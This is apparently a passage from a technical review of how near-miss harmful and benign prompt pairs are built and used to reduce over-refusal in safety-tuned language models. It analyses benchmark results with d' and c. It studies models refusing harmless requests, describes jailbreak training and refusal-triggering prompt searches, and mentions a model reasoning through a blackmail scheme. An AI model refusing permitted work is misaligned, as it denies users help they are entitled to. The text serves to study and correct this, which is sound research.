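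The alternative is to seek more information. If the text alone separates attackers from researchers with a d' of 1.0, and independent evidence about the sender has a d' of 1.5, a model that combined them ideally would reach a d' of √(1.0² + 1.5²), or about 1.8. A claim that attackers and researchers make equally often has a d' of 0, so it would not help the model tell them apart.

Most stated purposes are nearly worthless as evidence, because anyone can type one. Yet Saebo and colleagues found that unverified statements of purpose changed how often some models refused, sometimes in the wrong direction. Labellers need a rule for such claims. Ferrao and colleagues told their labellers to identify what the user was trying to obtain and to ignore any adversarial framing.

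Asking a clarifying question takes little effort and may reveal that the user needs only a safe part of the answer, but it delays honest users, and a prepared liar can answer it. Evidence that is harder to fake, such as proof of employment under a verified-access programme, better separates honest users from liars. However, it requires people to hand over personal information and may exclude students and independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. It also confirms only who someone is, so a verified scientist could still intend harm.

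## Making near-miss pairs

Everyday conversations are a poor source of requests to label. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that randomly sampled prompts produce very few false refusals, because models mostly go wrong on requests close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Researchers therefore write or generate such requests.

The term "near miss" comes from Winston, who developed his arch-learning program for a 1970 doctoral thesis. Two papers brought the idea into language processing in 2020. Gardner and colleagues had experts create **contrast sets** by making small changes to items in existing test sets, usually enough to change the right answer. Models did markedly worse on the changed items than on the originals. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton made the same kind of change to training data. They paid people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and the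 reverse, with as few edits as possible. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, while classifiers trained on both did well on both. A classifier can learn from ordinary reviews to associate "horror" with a low opinion, but the edited reviews counter this because the film's genre stays the same when the opinion is reversed.

### Ways to find borderline prompts

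Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand and modeled its unsafe half on contrast sets. They wrote 25 harmless questions for each of ten types of surface cue, including definitions ("What is LSD?"), historical events and nonsensical discrimination ("Why should white grapes not have kids?"). They used no ambiguous word twice, because a test made of similar items can give unstable results. Every prompt, safe or unsafe, is a one-sentence question, so a model can't tell the two halves apart by their form. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts rather than 250 because some serve as the contrast for two harmless ones.

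Writing pairs by hand keeps the labels clean, but the set is small and fixed. Cui and colleagues reported that Llama-3-70B, released in 2024, already answered nearly all the harmless questions. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the older over-refusal sets are now close to saturated, so they hardly distinguish between good models.

To get far more prompts, Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. Mixtral then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts likely to provoke a refusal. The first rewrites were poor because Mixtral often moved the crime into a film or added words such as "safe" and "legal". One prompt asked for bomb-making steps that complied with regulations. Cui and colleagues banned both tricks and gave Mixtral five good examples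 to imitate. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and the 80,000 that passed became OR-Bench.

An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, searched for refusals directly. Their program builds a prompt one token at a time, looking for tokens that give the prompt a high score:

score(q) = log P(q | context) + β log P(refusal | q)

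The first term is high when the prompt q reads naturally, and the second is high when the target model is likely to begin its reply with a refusal. β sets how much the second term counts. The prompts provoke no refusals when β is small and are often truly harmful when it is large, so An and colleagues used a range of values in between and labelled the results by hand. The resulting set, PHTest, has 2,069 harmless prompts and 1,191 that the researchers considered controversial.

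The search can find cues that nobody would think to write down. For example, some PHTest prompts provoke refusals without containing any alarming words. But the method needs access to a model's weights, and the prompts may mostly reflect the quirks of the three open models that An and colleagues used. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) describes a cruder search, which prompts a language model to add many sensitive words to a harmless instruction and explain why it is still harmless. This is easy to run, but the resulting instructions may not resemble anything a person would ask.

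*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses several language models to generate prompts. One model extracts the people, places, objects and concepts from existing toxic prompts. A second uses them to write a prompt that looks harmful but isn't, and revises it after a third judges whether it is unsafe. The pipeline keeps the prompt only if at least one model in a separate pool refuses it and a final judge confirms that it is harmless. Each of the 15,000 training prompts comes with an answer that names a safe and an unsafe reading of the prompt, responds to the safe one in detail, and explains the risk in the other.

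Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the same group of models refused the prompts in each set:

| Set | Prompts | Source | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Human authors | 12.1% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | Rewrites of toxic prompts | 6.2% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | Search against open models | 14.0% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | Competing models | 40.5% |

FalseReject is the hardest set, but not necessarily the best. To be included, a prompt had to make some model refuse, and a harmful prompt mislabelled as harmless does that more easily than a truly harmless one.

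Keeping only the prompts that a model refuses can sharply raise the share of toxic prompts in a set labelled harmless. Cui and colleagues' three-model vote approved 96% of safe prompts but also 16% of toxic ones. If 100 out of 1,000 rewrites are toxic, the vote approves 864 safe prompts and 16 toxic ones, so 1.8% of the approved prompts are mislabelled. If the developer then keeps only the prompts that a model refuses, and the model refuses 5% of the safe ones and 90% of the toxic ones, about 43 safe prompts and 14 toxic ones remain. A quarter of the "harmless" set is then toxic.

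Any set that selects prompts that models refuse can have this problem, including OR-Bench's subset of about 1,000 hard prompts. The hand labels from An and colleagues are a good safeguard. Zhang and colleagues had people check the 1,100 prompts in their test set, but their training prompts depend on the models' verdicts.

### Building the harmful side too

OR-Bench, PHTest and FalseReject consist mainly of harmless prompts without harmful partners. Several sets from 2026 build both sides together.

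*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) builds each pair from a written rule. Its pipeline takes a clause from a Russian code of professional ethics, invents a scenario around it, and writes two requests with the same setting, people and constraints, one that conflicts with the clause and one that is legitimate. The pipeline produced 3,433 pairs from fifteen codes. Because each pair belongs to a particular clause, a reviewer who doubts a label can look up the rule. A reader examined 745 clauses and found only 155 that a written answer could violate, so a long policy may yield fewer pairs than its length suggests.

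*The Safety Operator* (2026) controls the wording more tightly. In its 200 generated pairs, both sides are direct commands of 12 to 14 words that share key nouns. The benign side must not ask about preventing harm, because models almost never refuse such requests and would learn little from them.

Most of this work involves writing harmless requests that look dangerous. A model also needs training examples of hazardous requests that look harmless, or it may learn that a request without alarming words is always safe. Wintermute and colleagues avoided obvious warning terms when they wrote their hazardous biology tasks. Marshall and colleagues left the organism out of some prompts so that a list of pathogen names would not catch them, and varied the length, tone and directness of the rest. They then counted the prompts for each theme and type of organism, and had experts write more wherever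 they found a gap.

### Two pipelines

Xue and colleagues make the benign prompt in each pair by removing the harm from a harmful one. They give GPT-4o the harmful prompt and some worked examples. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in the prompt, then rewrites the prompt and must keep all of those events. If GPT-4o doesn't answer the rewritten prompt, they repeat the process with a different random seed.

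This gave Xue and colleagues 248 harmless prompts, compared with about 22,000 in the general data they used as an alternative. Each rewrite shares most of its content with a hazard in the same training set, as a near-miss pair requires. They acknowledge that GPT-4o can overlook subtle harm or remove too much useful context.

Another flaw in their filing-cabinet example is that GPT-4o added the words "legally and securely", the kind of label that Cui and colleagues had to ban. If many rewrites contain such words, a model could learn to answer any request that claims to be legal.

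López-Ávila and colleagues write new requests instead of editing old ones. Their pipeline covers political persuasion:

1. A model divides politics into subtopics, lists several points under each, and writes harmful requests in the voices of 38 personas. Each request has a target length, because uncontrolled generation produces too many short prompts.
2. For each harmful request, a model writes two more about the same event or institution. One is a harmful paraphrase, which asks for something like propaganda or targeted persuasion. The other is a benign counterpart, which asks for facts, history or an explanation.
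3. The model that will undergo training writes the replies. It receives an extra instruction to refuse the harmful prompts and none for the benign ones.
4. A safety classifier called WildGuard checks that the replies to harmful prompts are refusals. In a later version of the data, it also checks that the replies to benign prompts are not.

The resulting training data has 36,883 harmful paraphrases but only about 5,000 benign counterparts, so most of the harmful paraphrases have no benign counterpart. A developer could correct this by keeping more of the benign prompts.

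Another set covers alarming words on any topic, using a grid of 18 types of harmless prompt, many of them borrowed from XSTest. For seven types, the generator combines a dangerous-sounding term with a safe setting, such as "shoot" with competitive games or "morphine" with academic chemistry. It writes five short prompts for each combination and discards near duplicates. The grid produced 12,175 prompts, of which WildGuard rejected 157 as harmful. Another 63 were removed because the model did not give an acceptable answer, leaving 11,955.

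That last filter may do more harm than good. If the model refused those 63 harmless prompts, its refusals were the mistakes that the data should correct, and the developer could have kept the prompts by getting answers from another model. The prompts are also spread unevenly across the grid. Nearly half of the final prompts contain figures of speech or words with two senses, while only 60 concern nonsensical discrimination against real groups.

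### One pair from start to finish

Suppose a policy forbids helping people to track others in secret, and the starting point is a request for help with hiding a location tracker in a former partner's car. The car, the tracker and the former partner are harmless in themselves. The harm lies in tracking someone who doesn't know about it. A first attempt at the benign side might be:

> Explain how to legally install a hidden tracker in a car with the owner's consent.

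This fails for two reasons. The words "legally" and "consent" give away which side it is. The answer would also be as useful to a stalker as an answer to the original request, so the prompt isn't benign whatever it claims. The writer could ask for the opposite act instead:

> I'm a mechanic. Could you please tell me where to look if a customer thinks someone has hidden a tracker in her car?

The label is now sound, because the answer mainly helps the person who is being tracked. But the prompt is long and polite and states a profession, while the hazard does none of these things. A third version removes the differences:

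> Tell me how to find a tracker my ex hid in my car.

The writer then writes the harmful request as a command of about the same length, using the same three nouns, so that the two requests differ mainly in who is tracking whom.

Two reviewers who don't know the intended labels should now judge each request in the pair under the policy. Advice on finding trackers also tells a stalker where not to hide one, but such advice is easy to find, so the answer adds little to what a stalker could already learn. The benign request gets a full answer. The harmful request gets a refusal that explains what is wrong with secret tracking and has no stock opening, given what Kim and Kim found about fixed phrases.

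A model could still get this pair right by answering requests to "find" and refusing requests to "hide". A second pair with the verbs reversed makes that rule fail. Its benign request is for advice on hiding a new address from a former partner, and its harmful request is for help finding a former partner who has moved away. Both requests in a pair should go into the same dataset, either training or test, because otherwise the model will have trained on half of a pair it is tested on.

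### How pairs go wrong

If the harmful and benign prompts in a pair differ in a way unrelated to harm, that difference can become a new surface cue. López-Ávila and colleagues print two of their pairs, and in both the benign prompt is a question and the harmful prompt is a command. Two examples are weak evidence about thousands of pairs, but if the pattern holds across them, a model could do well by answering questions and refusing commands. One of the benign prompts also asks about the effects of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened.

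Weidener and colleagues matched their prompts well by topic, building 15 clearly hazardous prompts from the same database records as their dual-use prompts. However, their rules exclude any defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose from the hazardous prompts, while the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context. A model could therefore separate the two groups by checking for a stated legitimate purpose, which an attacker can easily supply.

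Another risk is taking the harmful and harmless prompts from different sources. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* contrasts the harmless XSTest questions with toxic prompts from another dataset, so a model can partly tell them apart by writing style.

Each of these faults leaves signs that a developer can look for before training:

| Fault | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One side is longer | Length predicts the label | Train a classifier on word counts alone |
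| One side is more polite, or always a question | Openings and punctuation predict the label | Train a classifier on the first few words and the final punctuation mark |
| Benign sides state a profession or claim to be legal | Some words appear almost entirely on one side | Train a classifier on keywords, then add the same claims to hazards |
| The sides come from different sources | Style predicts the label even when the topic is the same | Have one author or model write both sides |
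| Labels are wrong | Several good models "fail" on the same items | Relabel those items and a random sample, without showing the old labels |
| The pipeline drops hard prompts | Fewer prompts come out than went in | Save every rejected prompt and count losses by type and cause |
| A few types dominate | Counts per type are very uneven | Write more prompts for the rare types |
| Test pairs resemble training pairs | Scores fall on pairs from another source | Search for near duplicates across the two sets |
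| Benign sides are too obviously safe | No model refuses them | Try them on several models first |

If a classifier that uses only word count has an AUC of 0.70, length alone provides a d' of √2 × z(0.70), or 0.74. A model could gain that much apparent sensitivity without learning anything about harm. Small sets can't rule out weaker cues. Even if length is unrelated to harm, guessing that the shorter request in each pair is the harmful one will usually be right for 43% to 57% of pairs in a set of 200, and 47% to 53% in a set of 1,000.

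A keyword classifier's results need more interpretation, because some keywords express the harm itself. The classifier can be expected to beat chance if harmful requests contain "steal" more often than benign ones do. The developer should train it on some topics, test it on others, and look at the words it relies on most. Reliance on "please", "nurse" or "legally" would be a concern, because those words don't express the harm as "steal" does.

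Relabelling is expensive, so developers often leave it to a judge model, which may apply its own idea of harm instead of the policy. Anichkov and colleagues tested for this in a judge model that decides whether an answer breaks a clause. When they replaced the clause with one from another profession's code, 91.3% of the "violation" verdicts changed to "no violation". A judge that ignored the clause would not have changed its verdicts. The same test would work for a judge that labels requests.

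Dropped prompts are the easiest fault to miss, because the data that remains looks fine. López-Ávila and colleagues found that 8,009 of their harmful prompts, or 19.88%, were missing from one version of the training data. In nearly every case, the model had failed to refuse the prompt even when instructed to. These may be the prompts the model most needs to practise on, and training without them would leave the weakness in place.

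Trying again, several times if needed, with a stronger instruction in the later attempts cut the losses to 79 prompts, or 0.20%. López-Ávila and colleagues also tried attaching refusals that the model had written for other prompts. This takes less compute, but such refusals have to be vague enough to fit any topic, which makes them more like the stock refusals that Kim and Kim linked to over-refusal. There is no record of the prompts rejected from the earliest version of the data, so nobody can check which hazards it lost.

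## Training on near-miss pairs and what it changes

Fine-tuning on prompts with target replies usually minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the target | prompt and target so far)

The model is trained to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones. It can lower its loss on the harmful requests just by becoming more likely to refuse any request. Only the benign examples penalise that, so they largely determine whether the model learns to tell the two kinds of request apart or just refuses more often.

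Researchers usually publish error rates for these experiments, and those rates can be converted to d', which measures how well a model separates harmful requests from benign ones, and c, which measures its bias toward refusing or complying. When the harmful and benign requests come from different collections, comparing d' between two versions of a model on the same requests is safer than interpreting either value alone.

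### Adding the benign half of each pair

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation. After training on refusals alone, it refused 84.75% of such requests, up from 9.47%. Its rate of unsafe replies to three general collections of harmful prompts fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training covered only politics. But its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

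The change was almost entirely in the threshold. If the hits come from the political requests and the false refusals from XSTest, c falls from 1.68 to −0.83 and d' from 0.74 to 0.38. If the hits come from the general harmful prompts, with every safe reply counted as a refusal, c falls from 0.71 to −1.82 and d' from 2.69 to 2.35. Both calculations combine different kinds of test sets, so the individual values of d' mean little. In both, however, the threshold fell by about 2.5 standard deviations and discrimination did not improve.

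López-Ávila and colleagues tested near-miss pairs in separate training runs, with and without about 5,000 benign counterparts to the harmful prompts. For the benign prompts they replaced cross-entropy with a loss that measures how far the model has drifted from its original self:

loss = Σ P₀(token) × log[P₀(token) / P(token)]

P₀ is the original model's probability for each possible next token, and P is the probability from the model being trained. The loss is zero when the two match. On the benign examples, the loss therefore penalised the model for changing how it already replied to those prompts, rather than teaching it new answers.

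The table gives the results on 1,539 hazards and 1,539 benign counterparts from a separate set of pairs.

| Training | Hazards refused | Benign requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the benign counterparts | 91.88% | 32.94% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| With the benign counterparts | 87.72% | 4.16% | 2.89 | 0.29 |

The model's refusal threshold and its sensitivity both rose. The higher threshold explains why it refused fewer hazards. But if only the threshold had changed, a model that refused 4.16% of the benign requests would have refused just 54% of the hazards, and this one refused 88%. Unequal variances could explain only part of the difference, because even with a slope of 0.52, the lowest that Cacioli measured, the model would have refused 77%. With this many prompts, the sampling error in the sensitivity gain of 1.05 is only about 0.2.

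A bigger worry is that the same generator produced the training and test pairs. If the model learned an unintended cue in the generator's writing, such as the contrast between questions and commands in the published pairs, its d' would rise on these test pairs but the cue would be useless elsewhere. López-Ávila and colleagues also had not completed a full check for near duplicates between the training and test pairs. Each result comes from a single training run, and because that run added only the benign halves, it doesn't show what training on both halves of each pair would do.

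The source of the benign answers mattered too. In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added general harmless prompts to the political refusals. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless questions when trained with answers from an outside dataset. When trained with its own checked answers to nearly the same prompts, it refused 5.2%, but unsafe replies rose modestly. Outside answers may pull the model away from its usual way of replying, which its own answers would reinforce. Checking the answers may also explain the difference, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

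### Benign prompts that share only a style

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, used benign prompts that resemble the harmful ones more loosely. They studied jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised, for example as role-play, to get past a model's safety training. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 5,000 jailbreaks, sampled 64 replies to each, and used the combined votes of three classifiers to judge whether each reply was harmful. They kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and harmless replies, and trained the model on the hardest half, using one of its own safe replies to each prompt as the target.

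In another version, they alternated these prompts with harmless ones written in the style of a jailbreak, each paired with an answer the model had given. The table shows the results on WildJailbreak, which supplies both kinds of test prompt. The table's first column only approximates the hit rate, because it counts every reply that the classifiers didn't judge harmful.

| Training | Jailbreaks without a harmful reply | Harmless look-alikes refused | d' | c |
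|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 22.4% | 1.96 | −0.22 |
| Hardest jailbreaks only | 97.9% | 83.8% | 1.05 | −1.51 |
| Hardest jailbreaks and look-alikes | 94.9% | 49.0% | 1.66 | −0.81 |
| Random jailbreaks and look-alikes | 92.1% | 30.0% | 1.94 | −0.44 |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model much stricter and apparently worse at discriminating. Adding the look-alikes repaired most or all of that damage, but didn't make the model better than it was before training. The last row nearly matches what the original model would have achieved with a lower threshold. On test prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix, d' fell from 2.69 before training to between 1.87 and 1.96 in the two mixed versions.

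Any further training may cause some loss. When Gupta and colleagues trained the model on ordinary harmless prompts for the same number of steps, d' on WildJailbreak fell to about 1.6. Compared with that baseline, training on the look-alikes did help.

López-Ávila and colleagues measured the gain from political pairs by comparing two tuned models, one trained with the benign counterparts and one without. Given the results above, the rise from 1.84 to 2.89 may consist largely of discrimination that Qwen3-8B already had and that refusal training would otherwise have damaged. Their loss for benign prompts makes this quite likely, because it rewards staying close to the original model. If so, the benign counterparts mostly preserved a valuable ability rather than teaching the model a new distinction.

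### How close the match needs to be

The look-alike jailbreaks shared a style with the harmful prompts but not necessarily a topic. Xue and colleagues tested whether a closer match helps by training models on either their 248 harmless rewrites or the far larger set of general examples. They tuned the same "uncensored" Llama 3 they had used to test refusal triggers, and a similar version of Qwen2.5.

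JailbreakBench gives the fairest conversion because its 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts share a format. After generic training, the model refused every harmful prompt, so the calculation adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total number of prompts.

| Model and benign training data | Hazards refused | Benign requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before tuning | 20% | 10% | 0.43 | 1.05 |
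| Llama 3, generic data | 100% | 96% | 0.88 | −2.14 |
| Llama 3, matched data | 97% | 56% | 1.67 | −0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, before tuning | 22% | 6% | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5, generic data | 100% | 90% | 1.32 | −1.92 |
| Qwen2.5, matched data | 99% | 75% | 1.51 | −1.42 |

The matched data produced a higher threshold and a higher d' in both models, but with only 100 prompts of each kind and no misses after training on generic data, chance could explain either difference. A model that refuses more than half of the benign requests also still needs work.

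Other test sets show more clearly how much the matched data reduced false refusals. In Llama 3, it cut refusals of school maths problems from 95.75% to 0.99%, and refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts from 99.85% to 59.21%. However, it also raised missed hazards from 1.36% to 7.95% on SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals of benign requests below the level before tuning, but their own results for this kind of training contradict that. On Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, the untuned Llama 3 refused 5% and the version trained with matched data refused 21%.

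The most direct evidence that closeness matters comes from a smaller experiment, in which they used progressively looser rewrites as the benign training data.

| Benign training data | SORRY-Bench hazards refused | Koala requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, the rest kept | 92.1% | 21.1% | 2.21 | −0.30 |
| One detail dropped | 96.5% | 54.6% | 1.70 | −0.97 |
| Several details dropped | 95.8% | 60.3% | 1.46 | −0.99 |

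SORRY-Bench and Koala are very different, so these d' values aren't comparable with those from JailbreakBench. But all three models received the same requests, and sensitivity fell as the match became looser. Dropping one detail lowered it by about half a standard deviation, as expected from the idea of refusal triggers.

Xue and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in place of fixed target replies, using an automatic rule to score the model's own replies. After this training with matched data, Llama 3 refused 95% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests and 18% of its benign ones, for a d' of 2.51 and a c of −0.35. With generic data, it refused 100% of the harmful requests and 67% of the benign ones, for a d' of 2.14. Reinforcement learning did better than fixed replies with either kind of data, though these figures also come from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts.

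### Separating the prompts before safety tuning

Before any safety tuning, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* trains the model to represent toxic prompts differently from harmless ones that look toxic, without teaching it any replies. The aim is to reduce K, the measure of shared weights, before refusal training begins.

This is **contrastive learning**. The training program takes the model's activations for each prompt at a middle layer and measures the similarity of every pair, where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. It then pulls prompts of the same kind together and pushes prompts of different kinds apart. The paper does this with a formula from computer vision called Circle loss:

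loss = log(1 + Σ exp[γ(s₋ + m)(s₋ − m)] × Σ exp[γ(1 + m − s₊)(1 − m − s₊)])

Here s₋ is the similarity between a toxic prompt and a seemingly toxic one, and s₊ is the similarity between two prompts of the same kind. The paper sets m to 0.25 and γ to 16, so the loss pushes s₋ below 0.25 and s₊ above 0.75. The hardest pairs contribute most to the loss. A toxic prompt and a seemingly toxic one with a similarity of 0.9 add about 156,000 to the first sum, while a pair with a similarity of 0.3 adds less than 2.

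The contrastive stage used XSTest's 250 harmless questions and 500 toxic prompts from another dataset. It left the layers after the middle one unchanged, and ordinary safety tuning followed. The comparison method only added the 250 XSTest questions, with answers, to the fine-tuning data.

| Model and method | Safe replies to harmful prompts | OR-Bench prompts answered | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
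| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety tuning | 95% | 34% | 1.23 | −1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest added to tuning | 95% | 53% | 1.72 | −0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive stage first | 94% | 71% | 2.11 | −0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary safety tuning | 93% | 59% | 1.70 | −0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B, XSTest added to tuning | 91% | 59% | 1.57 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, contrastive stage first | 91% | 85% | 2.38 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary safety tuning | 72% | 72% | 1.17 | 0.00 |
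| Qwen2.5-1.5B, XSTest added to tuning | 77% | 69% | 1.23 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, contrastive stage first | 81% | 83% | 1.83 | 0.04 |

Compared with ordinary tuning, the contrastive stage raised d' by about 0.7 to 0.9 in all three models. Adding the same questions to the fine-tuning data clearly helped only one of them. XSTest is not a fair test here because the models trained on its questions, but OR-Bench comes from another source.

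The comparison with adding the prompts isn't quite even, because the 250 questions made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning data, while the contrastive stage trained almost entirely on them. Giving them more weight in fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap. The conversion also combines different test sets. The harmful prompts came from five other collections, and a classifier judged whether the replies were safe, not whether they were refusals. Differences in style between the sources may explain part of the gain.

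The contrastive stage also made the models somewhat worse at general tasks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 61% to 59% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. An AI judge preferred its replies to those of the ordinarily tuned model only 46% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B gained eight points on one science test but lost three on OpenBookQA. The paper calls these losses slight, but a six-point drop is large for a developer whose users mostly ask ordinary questions.

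The paper also tested two methods that edit a model's activations while it runs. One, Surgical, matched the contrastive stage on Qwen2.5-7B, answering 71% of the OR-Bench prompts with 93% safe replies. However, the judge preferred its replies only 36% of the time, so the contrastive stage did less damage to reply quality.

### Giving reasons in place of stock refusals

Developers can also change the refusals without adding look-alikes. Kim and Kim removed the stock statement from refusals and kept the reasons. Their models answered still more harmless questions when the reasons named the request, for example by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal rather than that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. With generic reasons, Llama-3.1-8B answered 66% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 80% with request-specific ones.

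Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals make a model worse at telling harmful requests from ones that only look harmful. The converted rates support this for Llama, but much less for Mistral-7B, another of their models.

| Model and training refusals | AdvBench hazards refused | XSTest questions answered | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stock refusal and reasons | 98% | 39% | 1.77 | −1.17 |
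| Llama, reasons only | 98% | 71% | 2.61 | −0.75 |
| Llama, request-specific reasons | 96% | 80% | 2.59 | −0.45 |
| Mistral, stock refusal and reasons | 99% | 49% | 2.30 | −1.18 |
| Mistral, reasons only | 96% | 75% | 2.43 | −0.54 |
| Mistral, request-specific reasons | 94% | 83% | 2.51 | −0.30 |

In Llama, removing the stock refusal raised sensitivity (d') by about 0.8, while naming the request seems only to have raised the threshold further. In Mistral, nearly all of the change was in the threshold. Its small rises in d' are within the rounding error of the published rates, because a refusal rate reported as 99% could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%.

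The result also depends on which harmful prompts are used. AdvBench's prompts are blunt and look nothing like XSTest's questions. When the hits come from MaliciousInstruct, the study's other harmful set, Llama's d' rises from 1.77 to 2.11 and then to 2.49, so naming the request appears to help after all. The unsafe contrast prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote for XSTest would have been a better choice than either set.

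The method takes few resources, and its side effects look small. Across six tests of general ability, the Llama model trained on reasons alone averaged 53.3%, and the one trained on both stock refusals and reasons averaged 54.1%. On four collections that include jailbreaks, their average rates of harmful compliance were 20% and 21%, respectively. Kim and Kim also tried the idea without training, by putting two worked examples of a refusal in the prompt of the base Llama model. Removing the stock statement from those examples raised the share of XSTest questions answered from 52% to 81%, while compliance with AdvBench rose from 4% to 6%. That would raise d' from about 1.8 to 2.4.

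### Reasoning about the request first

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, so developers can train them to consider in that reasoning whether a request is harmful. OpenAI introduced the best-known version, deliberative alignment, in 2024. This method trains models to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy and reason about how they apply before answering.

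Zhang and colleagues took a related approach with FalseReject, whose training answers discuss both a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt. They fine-tuned base models on about 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. For models without separate reasoning, adding FalseReject mainly reduced false refusals. Llama-3-8B's share of acceptable replies to harmless prompts rose from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test and from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench's hard prompts. It already replied acceptably to nearly all the harmful prompts. For models that reason before answering, adding FalseReject mainly improved safety. The share of acceptable replies to AdvBench's harmful prompts rose from 17% to 100%, and Llama still handled almost every harmless prompt well.

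These scores don't establish the large gain in discrimination they suggest, because the scoring accepts a cautious partial answer as correct for both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave every prompt the same kind of cautious partial answer would score 100% on both without distinguishing them, so the scores don't convert to a meaningful d'. FalseReject's training answers follow that format. All the prompts it adds are supposed to be harmless, so it is unlikely to have taught the models which requests are harmful, and the rise in safety more likely comes from the answer format.

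Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts and scored how harmful the reasoning and the final answer were. The reasoning usually stayed harmless, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. Their conclusion goes further than this evidence, because a model can consider a harmful reading of a request without writing anything harmful, and none of the prompts was ambiguous.

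Kim and Kumar's remedy is to reward a model for exploring the harmful reading and then recovering. On harmful prompts, the reasoning earns a reward equal to its harmfulness score, capped at 0.3, and the answer earns a reward equal to 1 minus its own harmfulness score. On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for being helpful. When they combined the rewards for the reasoning and the answer into one number, the reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts got worse. Applying each reward only to its own part of the reply made the training stable.

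Kim and Kumar report that their model, SEAR-1.5B, had the best balance between safety and false refusals among open models of its class and size. It performed about as well as TARS-7B, a much larger model from an earlier project that also used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning about safety. They attribute the gain to the model resolving ambiguity better, which would be a gain in sensitivity, but a better-placed threshold could also produce a good balance. The method has a drawback for products that display a model's reasoning. In the published example, the model goes through the steps of a blackmail scheme before deciding not to help.

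### Whether the order of examples matters

Experiments have studied easy-to-hard training in people, but no published experiment appears to have trained a model on near-miss pairs in that order and measured both kinds of refusal error.

The nearest test is by Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They used direct preference optimisation, in which each training example has a prompt, a safe reply and an unsafe one. Training raises the probability of the safe reply relative to the unsafe one, measured against a fixed earlier copy of the model. To rank the examples by difficulty, they compared the untrained model's own reply with the two given replies:

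margin = similarity to the safe reply − similarity to the unsafe reply

An example with a high margin is easy. The researchers sorted the examples into three stages of increasing difficulty, introduced harder ones gradually within each stage, and replaced the earlier copy of the model between stages.

Averaged over three models, the rate of harmful replies to unfamiliar prompts fell from 23.5% with random order to 9.9% with the full method. Easy-to-hard order alone reduced it only to about 19.3%, so order seems to help a little, and the rest of the gain depends on the other parts of the method.

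These figures provide almost no evidence about discrimination, because the false-refusal rates on XSTest were all close to zero. In two of the three models, they were between 0% and 0.3%, or less than one question in 250. Only Yi-1.5-9B had a rate high enough to convert to d'. The result would rise from about 3.4 to 4.2, but that calculation uses dissimilar test sets, and the model's false refusals changed by only about one question. A harder set of harmless prompts might have shown a difference in either direction.

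Kumar and colleagues also used "easy" differently from the experiments with cartoon demons. They called an example easy if the model already tended to give the safe reply, not if the harm was obvious. A blatant request for malware would count as hard if the untrained model would readily write it.

Gupta and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence about difficulty, but it did not test an easy-to-hard order. They presented the hardest jailbreaks first, and compared the hardest half of their prompts with a random half. They recommend the hardest half because, when mixed with look-alikes, it left fewer successful jailbreaks. Their results look less favourable when converted to a threshold and d'. On Llama-3-8B, the hardest half produced a lower threshold and a lower d' than the random half (1.66 compared with 1.94). On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, d' was almost the same, at 1.41 and 1.43. The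 hard examples seem to have improved safety mainly by making the models stricter.

Outside safety, the evidence that training on easy examples before hard ones helps is weak. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared this order with random order on artificial deductive reasoning problems and found no consistent advantage across several datasets and model families, with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The result may not apply to refusal training, because a program can check the answers to those reasoning problems. Still, a developer has little reason to spend much effort sorting examples by difficulty before trying random order.

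### Small models and familiar tests

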